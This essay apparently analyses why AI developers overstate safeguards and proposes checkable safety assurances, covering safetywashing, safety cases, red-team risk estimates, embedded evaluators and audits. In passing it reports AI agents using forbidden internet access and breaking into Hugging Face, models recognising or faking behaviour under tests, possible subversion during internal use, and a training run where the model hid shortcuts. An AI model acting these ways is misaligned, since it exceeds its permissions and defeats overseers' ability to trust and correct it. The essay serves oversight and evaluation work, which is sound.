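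Sellers may also find it easier to seem trustworthy than to prove their claims. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can attract more use through cues of trustworthiness, including flattery by the model, than by making its answers easy to verify, and that this incentive grows as more people use AI. The argument is theoretical and concerns chatbots' answers, but it applies at least as well to safeguards, which users are even less able to verify.

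### What a strong claim is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives affect wording. A developer whose filters block 80% of attacks in its own tests is choosing between three sentences for its launch post. Each would bring in some extra sales but carry some chance of a penalty, including fines, damages and lost business. The net value of each sentence is the gain from extra sales minus the penalty's size multiplied by its probability.

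| Wording | Gain | Chance of penalty | Net value, $20m penalty | Net value, $100m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 99% of attacks" | $10m | 10% | $8m | $0 |
| "Our strongest safeguards yet" | $6m | 1% | $5.8m | $5m |
| "Blocked 80% of attacks in our tests" | $5m | 2% | $4.6m | $3m |

With a $20 million penalty, the developer earns the most from the false claim. Once the penalty passes about $44 million, it earns the most from the vague sentence, which tells customers nothing useful. The accurate sentence is never the most profitable, however high the penalty, because it brings in fewer sales than the vague one and is slightly easier to sue over.

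This result assumes that an accurate figure carries more legal risk than a vague claim, which seems realistic while courts may dismiss vague claims as puffery. If the law required evidence for vague claims too, and the chance of a penalty for one rose to 5%, its value at the higher penalty would fall to $1 million and the developer would do better with the accurate claim. The accurate claim would also be the better choice if buyers learned to ignore vague claims and the gain from them fell to $3 million.

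Real penalties may be closer to the low end. The maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53 would reduce the value of the false claim only from $10 million to $9.9 million. Penalties also deter less when they come late, and the developer gains from the claim at launch. California's case over Tesla's product names took more than three years, and an AI developer would have replaced the model several times in that period.

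Developers can overclaim without lying. If several companies honestly estimate the strength of their safeguards, the most optimistic estimate will make the best advertisement, and competitors who describe equally strong safeguards more cautiously will look worse. An engineer who wants to qualify a claim also has to persuade colleagues to accept a less impressive sentence.

### Signs of overclaiming

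The theory predicts that developers will prefer measures that make them look good, and some safety tests suit that purpose. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether tests presented as measures of safety actually measure how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the capability ranking matched the ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

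Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of whether models recognise ordinary moral considerations and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A developer could therefore report progress on both safety tests by training a larger model, without changing its safety methods. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

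More capable models, by contrast, tended to score worse on jailbreak tests, with correlations between −28% and −43%. They were also more likely to flatter users and to contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The charge of safetywashing is therefore weakest against claims about jailbreaks, which take up much of the launch posts and system cards, and stronger against general claims that a model is more truthful or better aligned.

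Even there, the claim may be true. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful and benefits users, whatever caused the improvement. The claim becomes misleading when the developer presents the improvement as the result of safety work, or as a sign that the model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing and give an example from Google DeepMind, but they did not measure how often companies do it. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

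Companies' promises to governments are easier to check, at least in part. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

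The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues graded what companies disclosed, so the scores don't show whether a company kept its promise. A company that scored zero might have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, which is sometimes sensible. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, and some of the other companies barely develop models of their own.

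The scores are better evidence about unraveling. Most of these companies could have raised their scores by publishing a page or two on each commitment, without revealing secrets. Many didn't, which suggests that silence did them little harm. The vague wording of the commitments made it easier to stay silent, since a promise to "empower" safety teams doesn't specify what would count as keeping it.

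Staff at AI companies have described the pressures they work under. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns.

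These witnesses knew the companies well, but they weren't neutral. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and most of the signatories had already left their jobs. Employees who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to say nothing. Neither statement identified a false public assurance, so the statements are evidence of a motive to overclaim rather than of a particular overclaim.

### Developers who stress danger

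Some developers advertise how dangerous their models are, which seems to contradict the idea that they overstate safety. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

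The remark has some merit, because a warning that a model can break into most software is also a claim that it is very good at programming. A dangerous model also makes strong safeguards look more valuable, and Anthropic later sold both. But Altman runs a competitor, and OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work soon afterwards.

Anthropic also made a sacrifice by delaying the sale of its best model to the general public. The owners of the affected software could check the reported flaws for themselves, but customers can't check a claim like "our strongest safeguards yet". The warning may even have hurt the company in June, when an official cited the level of capability Mythos had set to justify treating Fable 5 differently from its rivals.

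Ding uses a mathematical model to examine a laboratory's motive for publishing evidence of a danger it has found. Publishing helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. If the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, it will warn only if doing so makes the world safer on balance, so readers can infer this from its decision to warn. An outside reward makes this inference unreliable, because the laboratory might then warn even when the rival's response does more harm than the defenders can prevent.

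Ding is writing about subsidies, but customers won through publicity would be a similar reward. The dispute over whether Anthropic's warning was candour or marketing therefore matters for more than the company's reputation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, and the two motives can coexist. The model also assumes that a warning reveals only the danger, whereas Anthropic published test scores with its warning.

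### Whether a failed assurance costs customers

No study appears to have measured whether an AI developer lost customers or market value because a safety assurance failed. Such losses are hard to study at the biggest developers because Google's share price reflects many other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when most of the failures in 2025 and 2026 happened. Anthropic lost sales while Fable 5 was offline, but a government order caused that loss, not customers losing faith in the product.

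An experiment on financial advice suggests that people do react to failures that affect them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Participants' trust changed substantially when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes loses nothing when a stranger jailbreaks it, so they would probably react less strongly.

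Developers may also care about trust for political reasons. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The results may differ because the first survey measured trust partly by asking whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and anyone who answers yes has less reason to want restrictions.

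### How readers take words and numbers

The best evidence on how people interpret cautious wording comes from studies of climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what range of probabilities the report's authors had in mind.

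Among readers without the IPCC's definitions, only 4.6% (three of 65) gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell within the official one. Among readers who could open the definitions at any time, 7.5% (five of 67) did. Being able to look up the definitions barely helped, so defining "universal jailbreak" in a footnote may not do much to change how readers understand it.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. Everywhere, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing the numbers next to the words helped considerably and doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

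This error can hurt an honest AI developer. Suppose the developer writes that a model is "very unlikely" to help with a biological weapon and means one chance in a million. If readers interpret that phrase as closer to 50% than intended, as they do "very likely", many will think the chance is near 30%. A competitor that writes "safe" avoids this problem. The finding probably applies well to AI, since it appeared in so many languages, but views on climate politics also affected people's readings. The IPCC's phrases don't go down to one in a million, so the studies don't show whether putting such a small number next to the phrase would help.

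#### The best case and the average

Qualifications in advertisements have a similar weakness. In *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (2012), a study for the FTC, Hastak and Murphy tested an advertisement for windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Interviewers in five shopping malls showed 360 homeowners one of three versions, took it away, and asked them about its message. The third version had an extra box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. About 115 people per version answered the main questions.

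| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the ad promised 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said the ad mentioned 25% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 26.1% |
| Believed all or almost all owners would save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Average saving they expected | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The words "up to" made no statistically significant difference to how many people understood the claim as a flat promise of 47%. The box halved the share who thought nearly everyone would save that much, but only about a quarter of people remembered the 25% figure, and the average expected saving hardly changed. The FTC concluded that companies advertising "up to" a figure should be able to show that customers are likely to achieve it under normal circumstances.

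When a launch post gives the best result and leaves the rest to the system card, its readers have to do more than readers of this advertisement did, because the correction is in another document. But these shoppers had to answer from memory, while someone choosing a model can reread the page.

#### Relative and absolute risk

Developers often report improvements in relative terms, such as "82% less likely" or "ten times more". Medical researchers have studied the effect of this wording for decades. A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues combined experiments in which people saw the same benefit described in relative and absolute terms. Readers understood the two formats about equally well, but the relative version made the benefit seem larger, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and was more persuasive, by about 0.7. Both effects are much larger than any in the recent experiments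 on AI labels.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this could work for a chatbot. OpenAI expected the share of replies that break its mental health rules to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. That sounds impressive when described as a third fewer violations, but trivial when described as one fewer in every 10,000 replies. Over a billion replies, it would mean 100,000 fewer violations.

### Labels, warnings and trust

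In several experiments, labels that vouch for an AI system hardly raised people's trust in it, though they should have if strong claims sell. Tausch and colleagues told some participants that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither message had much effect on trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but this difference was only descriptive. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) also found that the choice of adjective made little difference to how people judged a car's AI, though "trustworthy" made it seem somewhat more benevolent and easier to use.

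Warnings have slightly clearer effects. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report more moral trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 45% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

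The warnings did not reliably change what people took from the conversation, such as how sure they were of being in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than their title suggests. The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09, which is almost the same amount, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The more convincing result is that the same warning had almost no effect on people's willingness to apologise or make amends.

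*Safety Nudges* (2026) found something similar with prompts that appeared during a chat. Users rated the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study with 52 participants, Todkar (2026) reports that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. The study also shows how unreliable such self-reports can be. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who had seen one in bold.

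A longer text about danger can change readers' views more than a label can. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people before and after they read several pages about AI. The questions included whether safety testing works. Describing the AI in human terms made little or no difference, but the 97 participants who read articles warning of catastrophe changed their views substantially in a single sitting. This fits Altman's complaint that fear gets attention, though it doesn't show that fear sells subscriptions.

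These results weaken one assumption in the payoff example. If a certificate or a reassuring adjective barely affects consumers' trust, a strong safety claim may not win many of them over. The gain may instead come from business customers who have to justify a purchase, or from investors and officials, but these experiments studied none of those groups. Most participants also saw a label only once, in an imagined or artificial situation, while real customers see a company's claims for months.

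Nobody appears to have repeated the window study with a real launch post. A few hundred interviews could show how many people take "no universal jailbreak found" to mean that none exists.

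## How to write an assurance that can be checked

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants usually have to convince a regulator that a system is safe before anyone can use it. An international standard for such work, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. This is stricter than the everyday sense of the word. A developer that writes "our safest model yet" expresses confidence but gives readers no grounds for sharing it.

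### From engineering standards to AI

In 2020, Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues applied a similar idea to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that outsiders couldn't hold developers to broad ethical principles, and that developers should instead make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence. Their proposals included outside audits, red-teaming, bounties for finding safety problems and shared records of incidents.

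*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot on a website therefore doesn't automatically cover the same model in another company's app. In the simplest kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. Once a model has dangerous skills, the developer has to argue that its safeguards control them.

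UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards lead a developer towards the second kind of argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, follow the principles in five steps:

1. State which attackers and which harm the safeguards must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Test them.
4. Plan how to keep testing them after release.
5. Write out the argument that all this is enough.

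Reporting standards have a narrower purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for describing tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. A high score means readers can interpret the tests, but a clear report on a dangerous model could get full marks. STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, but not tests of its safeguards.

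### One safety case, link by link

Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at UK AISI, wrote their safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise the risk from novice attackers above a threshold. These attackers have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer checks users' identities, trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers, bans suspicious accounts and patches known jailbreaks every day.

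| Claim in the argument | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | Its own written policies |
| The red team is better at attacking than real novices | Skilled, well-paid attackers who own no shares in the company |
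| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert assessment |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that sabotage and faking are unlikely |
| The test doesn't overstate how much account bans slow attackers | A second red team, plus experts' allowance for illegal methods |
| The calculation that turns test results into risk is cautious | Expert assessment |
| If the safeguards suddenly collapse, there is time to react | A simulation whose assumptions experts have assessed |
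| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and the lack of likely saboteurs |

The red team doesn't produce a pass or a fail. It produces a curve showing how many harmful requests each attacker got answered after a given amount of time. The developer then estimates the harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards lower the risk by making each stage take longer. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant.

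Suppose that 20 novices a year each need answers to 60 requests and can use three answers a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, and 80% of them would persist that long. If those who finish have a 5% chance of success, and each success kills 500 people, the expected toll is 400 deaths a year. Suppose also that the red team needed 60 extra days to get past the safeguards, so the attempt takes 80 days. The expected toll then falls to 50 deaths a year if 10% of novices would persist that long, or 200 if 40% would.

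These invented figures show why the calculation is the weakest step. The red team's result was the same in both cases, but different guesses about attackers' patience changed the estimated toll by a factor of four. Such attackers are rare and secretive, so there is very little data to correct the guesses. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right if the developer publishes the guess, because outsiders then have a specific claim to dispute, such as "10% would persist for 80 days", rather than only "experts judged the risk to be low".

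The promise to act within a month is also weak. In one simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to act. But a policy is only evidence of what a developer intends. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May 2026, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. A record of how quickly a developer had dealt with past alerts would be more convincing.

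Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Newer models often recognise tests, which isn't the same as faking good behaviour, but a developer would now need fresh evidence for this claim. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can do damage within days.

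#### A real argument under review

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no.

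METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. METR could identify the specific faults because Anthropic had written out its reasoning. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Ten parts of a checkable assurance

Few customers will read a safety case, but a developer can put its most useful parts into a page or less. The last column gives reasons from the cases already described.

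| Part | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model, date, safeguards and interface | GPT-5.6 Sol kept its name after an August update |
| Harm covered | The specific outcome | "Safe" can mean almost anything |
| Attacker assumed | Skill, money and inside knowledge | UK AISI saw things a criminal couldn't |
| Effort spent | People, hours, attempts and methods | A short search finds less |
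| Result | Counts, thresholds and uncertainty | A 0% failure rate could come from ten trials |
| Not tested | Languages, settings and known gaps | X restricted Grok's account but not the chatbot |
| Who checked | Names, payment, access and redactions | A developer chooses which of its own tests to publish |
| Expiry | A date, and changes that end the claim sooner | Developers adjust classifiers after release |
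| Refutation | The observation that would prove it wrong | Thresholds can move after a failure |
| Response | What the developer will do then, and by when | Users need to know if they should stop relying on it |

The best system cards already include much of the first seven. The last three take little effort to write but are rare, perhaps because they commit the developer to something. A developer has to publish the refutation condition before release so that it can't change the condition afterwards.

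### Three claims rewritten

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model called Heron 2. Its marketing staff have drafted three sentences: "Heron is safe for teenagers," "Heron 2 is our safest model yet," and "Our testers found no universal jailbreak." The third refers to the invented chemistry test with eight specialists.

The launch post could use these short forms instead:

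- "Reviewers checked 3,000 conversations with users aged 13 to 17 and found no encouragement of self-harm. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000."
- "Heron 2 gave harmful answers to 60 of 1,000 difficult requests about weapons, down from 120 for Heron 1. On self-harm it gave 30, up from 20."
- "In 200 hours, eight specialists found no method that worked on 40 of our 50 dangerous chemistry tasks. The best worked on 31. They attacked only in English."

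The full technical forms belong in the system card, with a link from each sentence.

| Part | Teenagers | Comparison | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Heron 2 of March 1, teen app, all filters on | Heron 2 of March 1 and the last Heron 1, filters off | Heron 2 of March 1, website, strictest classifier setting |
| Harm | Encouraging self-harm | Usable help with weapons, and encouraging self-harm | Usable help with 50 listed chemistry tasks |
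| Attacker | None, ordinary users | None who adapts, fixed requests | Skilled outsiders without inside information |
| Effort | 3,000 random conversations from a trial, each read by two clinicians | 1,000 requests per harm, one answer from each model | 8 people, 200 hours, 2,000 attempts |
| Result | None harmful, 95% upper bound 0.1% | Weapons 12% to 6%, a fall of 3.5 to 8.5 points. Self-harm 2% to 3%, between a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 2.4 | Best method 31 of 50 tasks, 1,900 attempts blocked. No interval, since attempts weren't independent |
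| Not tested | Under-13s, languages other than English | New attacks, other harms | Other languages, automated attacks, looser settings |
| Who checked | A university clinic, for a fixed fee | The developer alone | An outside laboratory that holds the tasks |
| Expiry | September 1, or any change to model or filters | Covers only these two versions | June 1, or any loosening of the classifier |
| Refuted by | Seven or more harmful conversations in a new random 3,000 | A repeat in which Heron 2 does no better on weapons | Any method that works on 40 tasks, reported before June 1 |
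| Response | Tell parents in 7 days, close the app if not fixed in 30 | Correct the launch post in 7 days | Publish in 14 days, fix or restrict access in 30 |

The claim about teenagers sounds much worse after the rewrite, because "1 in 1,000" would allow 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. But the developer can honestly claim a lower rate if it checks more conversations. If it checked 30,000 and found none harmful, it could write "1 in 10,000". The refutation condition allows for bad luck. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a new sample would contain about three harmful conversations on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time.

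"Safest yet" doesn't survive at all, since Heron 2 clearly improved on weapons but may have got worse on self-harm.

A later discovery can't refute a claim that no jailbreak has been found, so the developer also has to say which discoveries by outsiders it will accept as proof that its safeguards have failed. An outside laboratory judges the entries because publishing the 50 tasks could help attackers, and letting the developer judge would let it avoid admitting a failure.

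### Bounties, warranties and correction logs

A developer can offer money for evidence that would refute its assurance. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI has opened a public channel for reporting safety and misuse problems, separate from its ordinary programme for software flaws. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer goes further and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. A price that low would serve as a warning, though a well-known buyer might encourage people to produce more jailbreaks.

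An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence by itself because, like FAR.AI's lower bounds on the cost of a jailbreak, it depends on how hard people looked. A developer that advertises an unclaimed bounty should also publish how many people tried to claim it and whether they had to promise secrecy.

Warranties could separate strong safeguards from weak ones more directly. For example, a developer might promise to refund $20 million in fees if someone refutes its claim within 90 days. A developer with strong safeguards and a 5% chance of being refuted would pay $1 million on average, while one with weak safeguards and a 60% chance would pay $12 million. If the promise brings in $5 million of extra business, it is worth making only for the developer with strong safeguards.

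Copyright provides a partial precedent. Since 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to defend some business customers against copyright suits over their models' output. No leading developer appears to offer anything similar for jailbreaks. One reason may be that customers aren't the main victims. A refund to a software company wouldn't help a hospital that an attacker had shut down, so liability insurance that pays third parties would be more useful. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is little history of losses from AI-assisted attacks. A single universal jailbreak could also cause many claims at once.

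Correction logs take much less work. OpenAI (2025) has a policy of assigning standard identifiers to security flaws that outsiders report in its products, and publishing the records on a public list that the whole software industry uses. A log of corrections to safety claims could work similarly. Each entry would give the original sentence, the new one, the date, the reason, and whether the original was already wrong when published. With such a log, readers could have looked up why GPT-5.5's score for resisting hidden instructions improved, instead of comparing two tables and guessing.

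### What outside evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Such tests have usually focused on a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also examine training, internal use and the company's procedures.

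Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

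| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | No veto. Anthropic can redact set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Under OpenAI's general terms, which allow redactions and requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
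| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about internal-only models, and possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's terms are clearly broader than OpenAI's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

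The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because an unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is the closest to testing an assurance sentence by sentence. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific developer claims. Apollo will examine four at OpenAI, including "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." One confirmed attempt would refute that claim. Another claim, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, leaves more room for argument about which tests are strong. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI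 formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

#### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's recent work shows both the value and the limits of access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure could be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was accurate on the central estimate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number, and only someone with access to the private report could have corrected them.

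METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to set categories. The report shows how much of an evaluator's evidence a developer can redact under broad terms, but it is not a fair test of the newer, narrower ones.

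Developers can also decline a test. Five weeks before Anthropic announced METR's new access, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had not submitted its latest model to a leading British safety institute. An assurance should therefore list the tests a developer refused as well as the ones it passed.

### Audit levels and the December deadline

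The word "audited" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to permanent access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes classifying audits by AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels rate how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so a company could fail a very thorough audit or pass a shallow one.

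Audits will soon be more common. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews.

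A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay the bill, a conflict of interest that *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses at length. On January 1, "We have appointed an independent auditor" will be a process assurance. It would be much more useful if it included the level of access, the auditor's right to publish, and the date of the first report.

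### What people have tried

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and bounties | Routine at the largest developers |
| Written risk arguments with outside review | Tried by Anthropic and METR |
| Scoring reports against STREAM | Tried by researchers on existing reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Started at Anthropic, pilots agreed at OpenAI |
| Auditors under the accord | Promised, not yet due |
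| Correction logs | In use for security flaws. For safety claims, only scattered dated notes |
| Misuse safety case with a numerical risk estimate | Published for a hypothetical developer |
| AI Assurance Levels | On paper |
| Warranties against jailbreaks | No known example from a leading developer |
| Assurances with an expiry date and a refutation condition | No known example from a leading developer |

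OpenAI also writes safety cases for its own training, and Transluce will be able to read some of that documentation. The table therefore understates what happens in private.

### Objections and replies

Publishing the hours of testing, thresholds, version dates and scores gives an attacker very little. Publishing the text of a jailbreak does help attackers, and a list of what nobody tested helps them somewhat. If a developer admits that its specialists attacked only in English, someone will try Swahili, but attackers try other languages anyway. A developer that is worried about a gap can test it before release or give the details to an outside evaluator first.

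Developers can object that precise assurances invite lawsuits. The objection is strong under current US law, because a court may dismiss a vague claim such as "our strongest safeguards yet" as puffery. The full technical form does reduce the risk of promising too much. "Blocks 95% of attacks" seems to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, while "blocked 1,900 of 2,000 attempts in March" is false only if the developer misreported its own records. That may not persuade a cautious lawyer. Business customers have more influence, because they can refuse to buy unless the developer puts the technical form into the contract.

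**Developers will train to the test, sometimes by accident.** In the Gemini training run that Google described in October 2026, a misapplied penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased. To detect training to the test, an outside laboratory can keep half of the tasks secret. If an attack works on 5% of the published tasks and 40% of the secret ones, the developer has mostly trained its safeguards to pass the published tasks. The laboratory has to pay to replace any secret tasks it reveals.

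Most people won't read the technical form, and the climate studies suggest that even readers who can open a definition gain little from it. This is a good reason to put the main limit in the launch post itself, as the three short forms do. The technical form is for readers such as journalists, rival laboratories and the security staff of large customers, who can find an error and tell everyone else.

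**Tests go out of date within weeks.** An assurance therefore needs an expiry date, and evaluators shouldn't wait for a launch to test again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week window, and METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of before each release. Repetition needn't be expensive. If specialists charge $400 an hour, running the invented 200-hour chemistry test every quarter would cost $320,000 a year. A developer that doesn't want to pay can let the assurance expire and mark it as expired on the page where it first appeared.
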